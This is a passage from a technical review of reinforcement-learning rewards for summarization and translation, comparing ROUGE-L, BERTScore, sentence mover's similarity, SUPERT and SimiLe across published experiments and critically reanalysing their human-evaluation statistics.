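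The ROUGE-L column may have a more important problem, because the printed score stays at 0.90 when a second "euro" is added. Under the standard formula, it should fall to 0.86, since the extra word lengthens the output but not the common subsequence, which lowers precision. Unless this is a misprint, the software apparently counted each distinct word only once. If the same software also computed the training reward, repeating a word didn't lower the ROUGE-trained network's reward, and part of the network's repetition came from the software rather than from ROUGE-L as Lin defined it.

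In other examples, BERTScore gave better wording a higher score when ROUGE-L did not, as researchers had hoped. For the reference "sensex falls in bombay stock exchange", the ROUGE-trained network wrote "sensitive index down on bombay stock exchange". Both networks trained on BERTScore with no ROUGE-L term wrote "drops" instead of "down", which is better grammar. ROUGE-L is 45.62 for both versions, but BERTScore rises from 70.03 to 73.92 with "drops".

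The same tolerance for near-synonyms produced "verbrugghe wins victory", about a Belgian cyclist who "takes prologue victory" in the reference. Changing "wins" to "takes" raised the headline's BERTScore by only 0.15 points, but its ROUGE-L by 11.69. The BERTScore reward therefore hardly discourages the clumsy verb, while an exact-match reward strongly discourages it, though only because the reference happens to contain "takes".

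Li and colleagues present the larger share of wording not found in the article as diversity. It shows that the network copied less, but not that the new wording was correct. Changing one word in a copied passage creates up to five new 5-grams, so changing one word in every twelve is enough to reach 42 percent, about the rate of the pure BERTScore network. The count is the same whether the changed words are good synonyms or wrong names.

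### What the judges preferred

For the human comparison, Li and colleagues drew 500 items at random and recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The judges saw the article but not the reference, and chose which of two summaries was more relevant to the article and which was more fluent, with ties allowed. One summary always came from the network trained on ROUGE-L plus next-word loss. The rates below are for the two alternatives compared with it.

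| Opponent and question | Collection | Win | Lose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore + next-word, relevance | Gigaword | 31.0% | 25.2% | 43.8% |
| BERTScore + next-word, relevance | CNN/Daily Mail | 51.1% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| BERTScore, relevance | Gigaword | 45.4% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| BERTScore, relevance | CNN/Daily Mail | 48.7% | 38.5% | 12.8% |
| BERTScore + next-word, fluency | Gigaword | 40.2% | 19.6% | 40.2% |
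| BERTScore + next-word, fluency | CNN/Daily Mail | 55.8% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| BERTScore, fluency | Gigaword | 45.4% | 28.8% | 25.8% |
| BERTScore, fluency | CNN/Daily Mail | 54.0% | 31.7% | 14.3% |

Judges favored the networks trained on BERTScore in all eight comparisons. Li and colleagues call the improvements significant but report no test. If each item had one judgment, the network trained on a mixture of BERTScore and next-word prediction had 155 wins and 126 losses on Gigaword relevance. If judges had no real preference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8 to 10 percent of the time, depending on the version of the sign test. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold. On the same assumption of one judgment per item, pure BERTScore's lead in relevance on CNN/Daily Mail has a p-value of about 0.015, and the other six comparisons have p-values below 0.0001.

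The assumption of 500 single judgments can't be right for CNN/Daily Mail, though, because each judgment would be worth 0.2 percentage points and a rate of 51.1 percent would be impossible. The Gigaword rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 500. CNN/Daily Mail must have had some other number of judgments, so its p-values are only rough. If several people judged each item, the evidence for a real preference is, if anything, stronger than those p-values indicate.

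The judges' choices also help test the claim that BERTScore needs no next-word loss. The judges compared both BERTScore networks with the same opponent, though never with each other. The network trained with next-word loss had the larger margin of wins over losses in three of the four comparisons. The exception was relevance on Gigaword, where the network trained on BERTScore alone led the opponent by 18.2 points and the one with next-word loss led by 5.8. Next-word loss was therefore not necessary to beat this opponent, but it may have helped.

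Neither relevance nor fluency covers accuracy, so a judge who followed the instructions could have preferred a fluent, on-topic summary that stated the reverse of what happened.

### How much of the preference was about repetition?

Paulus and colleagues had stopped their network at test time from writing any three-word sequence twice. Li and colleagues left this rule out to see how much the networks repeated themselves straight after training. A summary that never repeats three words in a row can't repeat five, so the rule would have cut the rate of repeated 5-grams to zero for every network. Leaving it out was fair for studying repetition, but it weakened the ROUGE-trained network in the human comparison.

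On CNN/Daily Mail, repetition could explain the entire result. If judges preferred BERTScore in about 27 percent of comparisons because the other summary was repetitive, and split evenly on the rest, that would produce the largest margin in the table, 55.8 to 28.5 percent on fluency. Pure BERTScore's lead in relevance would require only 10 percent. Both figures are plausible, since two thirds of the competing model's 5-grams were repeated. This doesn't prove that repetition was the reason, but the experiment can't rule it out.

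The Gigaword results are better evidence for BERTScore. The network trained with BERTScore and next-word loss repeated more words than the network it was compared with (20.15 against 11.57 percent), yet judges preferred its fluency by two to one. Counting repeated words is a crude measure for headlines, since even the reference about the Swedish vote uses "to" twice, but the judges must have liked something other than a lack of repetition. The BERTScore reward probably did improve the writing in one-sentence summaries.

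### Summarizers that could already write

The network in this experiment learned to write from the summarization pairs alone. By 2021, researchers usually started from a large network pretrained on general text. These networks already produced fluent sentences, so a reward had fewer obvious faults to correct.

Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, measured how much a ROUGE-L reward could add to ordinary next-word training. They first trained PEGASUS, a network pretrained for summarization, on each of nine datasets in the ordinary way, then continued with a mixed loss. They tested two methods. The first is self-critical training, except that it makes no update when the sampled summary scores below the greedy one. The second compares two or three candidate summaries and moves probability toward those with higher rewards.

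On CNN/Daily Mail, Parnell and colleagues' best version raised ROUGE-L from 37.94 to 38.28, but ROUGE-2 fell from 18.15 to 17.91. On the same collection, Paulus and colleagues had gained 3.6 points with a ROUGE-L reward, and Li and colleagues had gained 4.4. Across the nine collections, the largest gain was 1.5 points, for email subject lines, and no method improved ROUGE-L on medical research articles. Parnell and colleagues' results are averages over three runs with full training data. They conclude that a ROUGE reward does not easily lead to better performance, and they suggest trying BERTScore next.

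*RewardsOfSum* also weakens the case that BERTScore rewards are especially good at producing novel wording. With a ROUGE-L reward on CNN/Daily Mail, the share of three-word sequences in the summaries that did not occur in the article rose by up to 13.8 percentage points. Training on sampled outputs can apparently make a network copy less even if the reward counts exact word matches.

Even with pretraining, the network still needed the next-word loss. Parnell and colleagues varied the weight of this loss in validation runs with plain REINFORCE and all the CNN/Daily Mail data. ROUGE-L was 33.29 with a weight of 0.9 on the next-word loss and 0.1 on the reward, but only 0.35 with the weights reversed, which means the network no longer wrote usable summaries.

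As with PEGASUS, gains were small when *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (2021) used a ROUGE reward to train BART, another pretrained network, to summarize answers to questions. The paper attributes this to next-word training and ROUGE optimization pushing toward much the same summaries on that data. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), by contrast, reinforcement learning after supervised training improved a summarizer on all metrics, and the resulting summaries also did well on SummaC, an automatic check of factual consistency.

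Mrini, Liu and Dreyer (2021) compared BERTScore and ROUGE as rewards, unlike the three comparisons above. In *Rewards with Negative Examples for Reinforced Topic-Focused Abstractive Summarization*, they split each reference into sentences and trained BART to write one of them, given the article and a phrase that occurs in only that sentence of the reference. They used the 0.9984 mixture with both rewards.

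| Training (self-critical, with next-word loss) | CNN/Daily Mail BERTScore | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-L | New York Times BERTScore | New York Times ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 76.71 | 35.10 | 79.32 | 40.83 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 74.82 | 37.10 | 77.69 | 42.49 |
| BERTScore reward | 77.34 | 36.77 | 79.93 | 41.70 |

The earlier pattern also appeared with a much stronger network. The ROUGE-L reward lowered BERTScore on both datasets, while the BERTScore reward raised both BERTScore and ROUGE-L. On CNN/Daily Mail, the BERTScore reward raised ROUGE-L by more than four fifths as much as the ROUGE-L reward did. Judged by automatic scores alone, these results are a good argument for choosing BERTScore as the reward.

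Mrini and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of the two rewards, but their human ratings do not show which one produced better summaries. They were testing a new baseline for the policy gradient, the reward of a different sentence from the same reference. For each reward, two annotators compared summaries from models trained with this baseline and with the self-critical baseline, using 40 pairs per dataset. They did not compare summaries from BERTScore-trained models with summaries from ROUGE-trained ones.

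### BERTScore against the source

In one later experiment, people did judge accuracy, but BERTScore compared the summary with the source instead of a reference. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Factuality in Multimodal Abstractive Summarization*, trained summarizers that receive a text and one or more images. Three quarters of their score is BERTScore precision, computed with a version of RoBERTa further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The remaining quarter is the similarity between the summary and the images. During training, they alternated between this score and ROUGE-2 against the reference, with some next-word loss added.

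Three annotators judged each summary of 100 test items from a collection of short news texts with pictures. They found the summaries faithful to the text in 88.67 percent of judgments before reinforcement learning and 95.00 percent after (p = 0.002). Faithfulness to the image rose from 52.67 to 55.00 percent. ROUGE-L hardly changed.

This is the best evidence from human judgments that a reward containing BERTScore can go together with more accurate summaries. It doesn't isolate BERTScore's effect, because the reward also contained ROUGE-2 and the image score, and the comparison network had no reward training. A model can also easily raise its precision against a source by copying from it, since copied words find nearly perfect matches, and copied sentences are usually true to the text. A BERTScore reward against a reference instead encourages the model to say whatever the reference's writer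 chose to say.

### A dialogue summarizer from 2026

Researchers now mostly train large language models, usually with GRPO. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 to summarize customer-service conversations. They added the rewards one at a time, so readers can see the effect of BERTScore on its own.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
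|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 77.29 | 51.11 | 44.05 |
| BERTScore reward | 83.42 | 48.40 | 42.35 |
| BERTScore + ROUGE rewards | 83.50 | 58.80 | 49.75 |
| BERTScore + ROUGE + length rewards | 83.58 | 59.05 | 50.05 |

Unlike in both earlier studies, the BERTScore reward lowered ROUGE, and it did so for the smaller model too. Adding a ROUGE reward raised ROUGE-L by 7.4 points without lowering BERTScore. Summaries with nearly the same BERTScore can therefore share very different amounts of wording with the reference, and a reward based on BERTScore alone doesn't control that amount. The lower overlap might come from good paraphrases or from worse summaries. Human ratings could have shown which, but Mei and colleagues collected none.

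A program measured accuracy by splitting each summary into single claims and checking each claim against the conversation. The test used English chat dialogues and a newer model, Qwen3. When Qwen3 had been trained on BERTScore, ROUGE and length and reasoned before answering, the program found support for 68.5 percent of its claims, compared with 75.5 percent of those in the human-written references. Adding a reward from a model that graded coverage, inference, faithfulness and conciseness raised the figure to 83.5 percent but lowered BERTScore from 74.67 to 73.32 and ROUGE-L from 47.58 to 46.43.

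## Did sentence-embedding rewards produce better summaries than ROUGE rewards?

In both experiments with human raters, summaries from models trained with sentence-embedding rewards were rated higher than those from models trained with ROUGE-L rewards. The larger experiment found a clear preference, but its raters did not see the original articles. Raters in the smaller experiment read the articles and also found the embedding-reward summaries more accurate, but the difference was so small that a sample of 50 articles is barely enough to establish it.

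### One starting network, four rewards

After comparing metrics, Clark and colleagues ran a training experiment on CNN/Daily Mail. They trained a small recurrent pointer network to predict the next word, then started four runs of self-critical training from that network. The runs used the same settings, but each had a different reward in its mixed loss. The reward's weight in this loss began at 0.97 and then increased.

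Each of the four runs used a different reward: ROUGE-L, sentence mover's similarity, word mover's similarity, or a combined measure that weights words and sentences equally. Word mover's similarity applies the same calculation as sentence mover's similarity, but to single words. The three embedding rewards used fixed word vectors, and their scores in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Word mover's | Sentence mover's | Combined |
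|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-word only) | 36.95 | 34.00 | 13.02 | 90.05 | 32.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.46 | 34.39 | 13.07 | 86.48 | 31.87 |
| Word mover's | 38.17 | 34.97 | 14.52 | 95.68 | 34.77 |
| Sentence mover's | 38.52 | 35.33 | 15.15 | 96.65 | 35.50 |
| Combined | 37.20 | 34.15 | 13.32 | 91.09 | 32.64 |

The sentence mover's reward gave the highest results on every score, including ROUGE-L, where it beat the ROUGE-L reward by almost a point. This is odd, because a network should do best on the score it is trained on, and in the BERTScore experiments the ROUGE-L reward did give the highest ROUGE-L. Here it improved on the starting network by only 0.39 points. Clark and colleagues list an earlier pointer network that reached 35.49 with the same kind of reward, and they explain that earlier systems were more complex and more heavily tuned. Still, their ROUGE-L run probably fell well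 short of what the reward can achieve, which would make it a weak baseline.

The network trained with the combined reward also scored lower on the combined measure itself (32.64) than the network trained on sentences alone (35.50). With one network per reward, it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the rewards and how much from luck in training.

### What the 300 judgments can support

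Clark and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare two summaries of each of 100 test articles. One of the two always came from the ROUGE-L network. Three workers judged which summary in each pair repeated fewer ideas, which expressed its ideas more clearly (coherence), which had fewer superfluous details (focus), and which communicated the article's content better overall.

| Reward and question | Preferred to ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L preferred | No difference |
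|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence mover's, non-redundancy | 144 | 64 | 92 |
| Sentence mover's, coherence | 170 | 83 | 47 |
| Sentence mover's, focus | 174 | 79 | 47 |
| Sentence mover's, overall | 179 | 85 | 36 |
| Word mover's, overall | 160 | 108 | 32 |
| Combined, overall | 179 | 84 | 37 |

The paper's percentages look larger than these counts because they leave out ties. Its overall figure of 67 percent for the sentence mover's reward is 179 of the 264 judgments that weren't ties, or 60 percent of all 300. Clark and colleagues also report a 69 percent improvement over ROUGE-L in non-redundancy, but that figure is the share of non-tied judgments that favored the sentence mover's summary. With ties included, the share is 48 percent.

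They report that every difference is significant at p < 0.001. But three people judged each pair of summaries, and their judgments aren't independent, because a bad summary will put off all of them. In the worst case, the three judges always agree and the study has only 100 independent comparisons. The overall result for the sentence mover's reward would then be about 60 wins against 28 losses. That would still happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the preference for these particular summaries is real. The evidence for the word mover's reward is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.07 under the same assumption.

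It is less clear what the judges preferred, because they saw neither the article nor the reference. They could tell whether a summary repeated itself or rambled, but not whether it communicated the article's content, which was the subject of the overall question. For example, one sentence mover's summary said that Priscilla Presley was going to get married, and judges who had not read the article could not know that she was only going to witness a wedding. In Li and colleagues' BERTScore experiment, the judges could see the article.

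The network trained on the combined reward scored almost the same as the starting network on every automatic metric (34.15 against 34.00 on ROUGE-L, for example), yet judges preferred it to the ROUGE-L network by the same margin as they preferred the sentence mover's network. They might have preferred the starting network to the ROUGE-L network too. If so, the experiment is evidence that ROUGE-L training made summaries worse, but little evidence that embedding rewards made them better. Paulus and colleagues' ratings are evidence against this explanation, since their mixture of ROUGE-L reward and next-word loss did slightly better than next-word training alone. Clark and colleagues did not include summaries from the starting network in the human comparison, so their data can't show whether judges would have preferred them.

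### A Turkish experiment in which raters read the article

Word matching is an especially poor measure of similar meaning in Turkish, where nouns and verbs take many different endings. *Abstractive summarization with deep reinforcement learning using semantic similarity rewards* (Beken Fikri, Oflazer and Yanıkoğlu, 2023) gives two ways of saying "I want to call the embassy". The two verbs for "call" require different endings on "embassy", so the sentences have only one word in common and the ROUGE-1 score is 0.25.

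Their rewards came from a Turkish version of BERT. They trained it first on sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and then on pairs rated for similarity. All the pairs were machine-translated from English. One reward used a bi-encoder and the other used a cross-encoder, which reads the output and reference together.

Before training a summarizer, they checked the scores against human ratings of 50 machine-written summaries. Averaged over relevance, consistency with the article and fluency, the ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the cross-encoder, 0.49 with the bi-encoder, 0.38 with BERTScore and 0.35 with ROUGE-L. The cross-encoder's advantage is less certain for consistency alone. Its ordinary correlation was 0.40, against 0.27 for ROUGE-2 and 0.28 for ROUGE-1, the highest of the three ROUGE scores, but its rank correlation was 0.34, slightly below ROUGE-2's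 0.36.

The summarizer was mT5, a network pretrained on text in 101 languages. Beken Fikri and colleagues trained it to predict the next word on 249,277 Turkish news articles with their published summaries, for 15 passes over the data. They then trained it for one more pass, using either next-word loss alone or a mixed loss that included a ROUGE-L, bi-encoder or cross-encoder reward.

The rewards barely changed the automatic scores. Compared with another pass of next-word training, the bi-encoder reward raised bi-encoder similarity from 66.39 to 66.68, and the cross-encoder reward raised cross-encoder similarity from 59.23 to 59.29. The extra pass alone had raised cross-encoder similarity by 0.66, eleven times as much as the cross-encoder reward did. ROUGE-L changed by less than 0.1 in both cases, and BERTScore fell by 0.12 and 0.14. The paper concludes that the rewards also improved BERTScore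 and ROUGE, which does not fit these figures.

The loss weights may partly explain the small effect. The reward had a weight of 0.95 and next-word prediction had a weight of 0.05. At an advantage of 0.02, the sampled summary's log-probability has a weight of 0.019 and the reference summary's has a weight of 0.05, so next-word prediction outweighs the reward by 2.6 to 1. With Paulus and colleagues' weights, the reward would outweigh next-word prediction by about 12 to 1 at the same advantage. These ratios hold if both losses are averaged over the tokens of a summary. The paper's formulas average only the reward term, which would make the reward even weaker.

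### Small gains, including in accuracy

Five native speakers read 50 articles and rated three summaries of each article for relevance, consistency and fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ratings were used to test the bi-encoder reward on half of the articles and the cross-encoder reward on the other half.

| Training | Consistency, bi-encoder half | Average, bi-encoder half | Consistency, cross-encoder half | Average, cross-encoder half | Consistency, all | Average, all |
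|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.17 | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.18 | 2.99 | 3.38 | 3.26 | 3.28 | 3.13 |
| Similarity reward | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.54 | 3.29 | 3.47 | 3.25 |

The similarity rewards came first on average in both halves, but their lead over the ROUGE-L reward is only 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Such differences can vary by more than that between sets of articles. The ROUGE-L reward was 0.07 points worse than next-word training on one set of 25 articles and 0.20 points better on the other, a swing of 0.27 points, which is more than twice the similarity rewards' lead.

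The rise in consistency is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the suspicion that similarity rewards sacrifice accuracy. People who had the article in front of them rated factual agreement at 3.47 for the similarity reward and 3.18 for next-word training, and the similarity reward led in both halves. Beken Fikri and colleagues report no significance test. If we treat the 250 ratings of each system as independent, the rise over next-word training is about 2.4 standard errors, which would pass the usual significance threshold, but the lead over the ROUGE-L reward is about 1.6, which would not. The ratings are not independent, because five people rated each summary, although the same people rated all three summaries of an article, and a test that used this pairing could be more sensitive.

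Agreement among the raters was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.17 for relevance, 0.18 for fluency and 0.22 for consistency. It had been 0.33 to 0.35 in the earlier round on 50 summaries. Beken Fikri and colleagues partly attributed the drop to the heavier workload of rating 150 summaries. Low agreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it isn't evidence that the gain is false, but a larger study is needed to confirm the gain.

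The size of the effect is also uncertain because the sample included only articles for which all the systems had written different summaries. When two systems write the same summary, the difference between them is zero, so the average gain over the whole test set must be smaller than the average gain in the table.

In one printed example, a similarity reward made a summary more accurate without correcting its worst mistake. The article reports an attempted robbery in "the capital, Tbilisi", and never names the country. The network with next-word training wrote that Tbilisi is the capital of Italy and that police detained three people, though there was only one suspect. The network with the cross-encoder reward also placed Tbilisi in Italy, but it correctly wrote that the suspect let a woman go and surrendered. The reference also mentions the surrender, and this summary's cross-encoder score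 was 72.70, compared with 65.10 for the next-word network's. The ROUGE-L network's summary placed Tbilisi in the Turkish province of Antalya and received almost the same cross-encoder score, 72.69.

In a second example, both encoders scored a false summary higher than a true one. The article says that residents found two dead squirrels hanging from a tree and that the teams they called took the animals down. The next-word network wrote that the residents saw the squirrels, which is true. The ROUGE-L network wrote that the residents took them down, which is false, then began a sentence about the police that was cut off by the length limit. The cross-encoder gave the false summary 70.12 and the true one 69.53, while the bi-encoder gave them 64.67 and 63.03. The false summary may have scored higher because the reference also mentions the police.

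### Comparing the summary with its source

Some researchers dropped the reference summary and rewarded similarity to the source instead. Any collection of articles can then serve as training data, but a single vector for a long source is a bad standard of comparison. Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020) measured this problem in *SUPERT* by comparing automatic scores with human ratings of how much important content each summary contained. The summaries were at most 100 words long, and each covered ten news articles on one topic.

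On the 2008 data, the cosine similarity between the average Sentence-BERT vectors of the summary and the sources correlated with the ratings at 0.304. Soft matching between the summary's tokens and those of the sources, as in MoverScore, raised this to 0.466. Gao and colleagues then replaced the full sources with a pseudo-reference, a stand-in for a human summary made up of the first ten sentences of each article, which raised the correlation to 0.492. Ten random sentences per article gave only 0.163, and more elaborate methods of finding central sentences did no better than taking the opening ones, because news stories put the important things first. ROUGE-1 with human references reached 0.747, so having a human reference mattered more than using embeddings for telling good summaries from bad ones.

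Gao and colleagues used the score, called SUPERT, to train an extractive summarizer by reinforcement learning. They compared it with two other rewards that need no reference, one that compares the distribution of words in the summary and sources and one built from older heuristics. Averaged over ten runs on the 2008 data, ROUGE-2 was 0.102 with SUPERT, 0.090 with word distributions and 0.087 with the heuristics. The order was the same on the 2009 data. They left human evaluation for later and did not train on ROUGE against real references, so the experiment shows only that SUPERT is a better reward than the two other reference-free rewards, at least by ROUGE. Part of the gain may come from learning to favor opening sentences, a preference built into the pseudo-reference.

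### What stops the model from copying?

Like a BERTScore reward computed against the source, this reward encourages copying. If similarity were the whole reward, the source itself would be the highest-scoring summary.

An extractive summarizer works by copying sentences, so only the length limit restricts how much it copies. The articles in Gao and colleagues' data average 611 words in 24 sentences, or about 25 words per sentence. A 100-word summary therefore has room for about four sentences, while the pseudo-reference for the 2008 data has a hundred. The reward can only influence which sentences the model selects.

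Sentence compression applies the same idea to single words. The model labels each word of a sentence "keep" or "delete", and policy gradient training can reward the labels that produce a good short version. Such a model can't invent a name, but it can still produce a false sentence, because deletion joins words that were far apart. In one source sentence, Shimon Peres was confident that a ceasefire in Lebanon would hold because it was in the interest of both countries as well as Syria. A search program that only deletes words turned this into "israeli prime minister shimon peres confident in syria".

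The example comes from Hyun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*, who trained a pretrained network, T5, to write its own short versions of Gigaword sentences without any references. For a source x and a requested length of l words, the main part of the reward is

r(y) = [1 + cos(f(y), f(x))] / 2 + exp(−PPL(y) / 1000) + exp(−| |y| − l | / 10)

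The first term is the similarity of the two sentence vectors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. PPL is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the summary. Hyun and colleagues had fine-tuned that model on news headlines, so text that reads like a headline scores better. The last term is 1 when the summary has exactly the requested length and falls as the length differs more. A further term, which matters most for very short summaries, pulls a weak summary toward a better one of a different length.

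Suppose the source has 30 words and the requested summary length is 10. Leaving fluency aside, a complete copy scores 1 for similarity and exp(−2) = 0.135 for length, for a total of 1.135. A ten-word summary whose vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the source scores 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. An eleventh word would lower the length score by 0.095, and the cosine would have to rise by 0.19 to make up for it.

The length term does not stop the network from copying the first ten words of the source and breaking off, and the similarity term hardly does. Measured with Sentence-BERT, summaries cut off after ten words have an average similarity of 0.884 to their sources, compared with 0.897 for the trained network's summaries. The gap is much wider on the fluency term, at 0.729 against 0.886. It is therefore mainly the language model that keeps the network from truncating the source, because it gives broken-off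 sentences lower scores than headlines.

Removing the similarity reward lowered ROUGE-L against human headlines from 27.12 to 25.52, and removing the fluency reward lowered it to 25.34. Replacing similarity with a reward for being able to reconstruct the source word by word gave 25.44, about the same as having no content reward. The system also used its rewards at test time to choose among several candidate summaries, so the scores reflect selection as well as training.

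Three native speakers compared 100 of the ten-word summaries from Hyun and colleagues' network with those of two extractive systems, with the source sentence in view. By majority vote, the network preserved the content better than the deletion program in 52 cases and worse in 17. It did better than a faster extractive network in 69 cases and worse in 27. These are good results for a system trained without reference summaries, but neither extractive system was trained with a ROUGE reward.

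The network also took most of its words from the source. Only about half of the ten-word summaries contained a word that was not in the source. Those that did had 1.35 new words on average, and 38 percent of the new words were prepositions or conjunctions. Rewarding similarity to the source gives the model little reason to paraphrase, so it makes little use of the freedom of wording that led researchers to try embeddings.

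### Are the references worth imitating?

Rewards that use a reference are instead limited by its quality, because they reach their maximum when the output is identical to it. In CNN/Daily Mail, the references are bullet points written for a news site.

*Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) compared these bullet points with summaries by BART, which was trained to summarize on the same collection with ordinary next-word prediction. Mechanical Turk workers, all with a US bachelor's degree, read 50 articles and rated both summaries of each from 1 to 4. The analysis excluded the fastest workers, who had apparently not read carefully, leaving 94 people and 470 responses.

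| Summary | Creativity | Readability | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.70 | 3.05 | 2.68 | 2.81 |
| BART | 2.80 | 3.39 | 3.12 | 3.10 |

The network's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries it had learned from, and the paper reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for readability and relevance. These p-values are too small because they treat 470 responses to 50 articles as independent, but the 0.44-point gap in relevance is large on a scale whose top and bottom are only three points apart. The instructions for relevance asked about both important and accurate information, so the ratings can't show how much of the gap came from each.

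One article in the collection is about the model Alessandra Ambrosio in an online shop's advertising campaign. In its reference summary, she is a "mother-of-two, 34", without a name. Website readers could see who she was from the headline just above, but the summary alone doesn't identify her. If a network added her name, its BERTScore precision would usually fall because the reference has no good match for it, so the network would learn from the reward to leave the name out.

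A summarizer that always reproduced the reference would earn the maximum from every similarity reward, but readers like these would rate its summaries about 2.81. BART scored 3.10 without any such reward. Moving BART's summaries closer to the references could still improve their choice of content for a while before it started to import the references' faults, because the summaries, with a ROUGE-L of 40.82, are far from identical to the references. But the ratings suggest that the early experiments are a poor guide to later networks. Clark and colleagues' recurrent network could improve a lot by imitating even a mediocre reference. Imitation offers less room for improvement when a network already writes better summaries than the reference, whether the reward counts words or compares vectors.

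One direct test is to train BART for similarity to the references and have people compare its summaries with those of ordinary BART. The first version of the same paper described such a model, SemSim, and reported human ratings of its summaries alongside BART's and the references. The researchers later found flaws in SemSim's design and implementation, and removed the model and its results from the final version. That version still recommends semantic similarity as a training objective but contains no experiment that tests it.

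## What happened in translation and in generation from structured data?

Translation is a fairer test of a reference-based reward than news summarization, because good translations of a sentence have to state the same facts, whereas good summaries of an article can select different ones. Only one research group had people rate the translations. Raters scored the model trained with a sentence-embedding reward above the one trained with a BLEU reward for three source languages and below it for the fourth. Using BERTScore as the reward slightly improved automatic scores in translation. In generation from meaning graphs, BERTScore's greedy matching led to lower scores than ordinary training, while one-to-one matching led to higher ones.

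### Minimum risk training

Translation researchers often used minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, took over from older statistical systems. Self-critical training compares one sampled output with the greedy output. Minimum risk training compares several candidate translations of the same sentence with one another. It first rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they sum to 1:

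Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

The sum runs over the candidates, and α controls how strongly Q favors the more probable ones. The risk is the expected cost under Q, where the cost is, for example, 1 minus the BLEU score:

Risk = Σ Q(y) cost(y)

In an example from Shen and colleagues, three candidates score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If Q gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected score is 0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.83. With α = 1, the gradient for each candidate's log-probability is its probability under Q times the difference (its score minus the expected score). With the initial probabilities, the gradient is +0.10 for the first candidate, −0.10 for the second and 0 for the third. As in GRPO, a candidate's probability rises only if it scores better than its competitors on average.

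Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 candidate translations and added the reference. Later systems often took 8 or 12 from beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the most probable partial ones. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved that the rescaled version does not maximize the expected reward over everything the network might write. In their small counterexample, the best parameter value is 0.25, but the method converges to about 0.295.

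### SimiLe and its length penalty

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, replaced BLEU in this method with a reward called SimiLe. Its main part, SIM, is the cosine between two sentence vectors, each the average of the vectors of the sentence's word pieces. They learned these vectors from 16.77 million pairs of English paraphrases. For a sentence s, its paraphrase s′ and another sentence t, the loss is

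max(0, δ − cos(s, s′) + cos(s, t))

The loss reaches zero once s is closer to its paraphrase than to t by a margin of δ. The sentence t is the most similar one from a large batch, so the vectors had to separate sentences that are easy to confuse.

With SIM as the only reward, nothing stopped the network from writing long sentences that repeated words. The averaging explains why. If an output is the reference written out twice, every vector occurs twice as often but the average stays the same, so SIM is exactly 1. A penalty for excess length alone favored short sentences. Wieting and colleagues therefore penalized any difference in length:

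SimiLe = [exp(1 − longer length / shorter length)]^α × SIM

Here α is a separate setting, either 0.25 or 0.5. The doubled reference now scores 0.78 or 0.61.

SIM also ignores word order, so it doesn't measure fluency. To compensate, the researchers gave next-word loss a weight of 0.2 or 0.3. They trained small translation networks on 207,678 to 284,286 sentence pairs per language, with eight candidate translations for each sentence. Translators then rated 200 outputs per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the reference's information.

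| Source language | BLEU: next-word only | BLEU: BLEU reward | BLEU: SimiLe | Rating: next-word only | Rating: BLEU reward | Rating: SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.95 | 28.28 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.29 | 17.51 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.92 | 18.23 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.00 | 15.28 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training with SimiLe as the reward led to higher BLEU scores than training with BLEU as the reward in all four languages. Wieting and colleagues attribute this to SimiLe giving partial credit. Minimum risk training learns only from differences between candidates' scores, and two candidates for the same sentence had different SimiLe scores 99.0 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for BLEU.

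The ratings were less encouraging. All the systems did poorly, averaging near 1 on a scale that goes up to 5. SimiLe's lead over the BLEU reward was statistically significant for German and Russian and just missed the threshold for Czech (p = 0.06). Its lead over ordinary next-word training was significant only for Russian. In German, more than half of SimiLe's 0.15-point lead over the BLEU reward arose because the BLEU reward lowered the ratings. Like Beken Fikri and colleagues' sample, this one also left out sentences for which the two rewards produced the same translation, which inflates the average difference.

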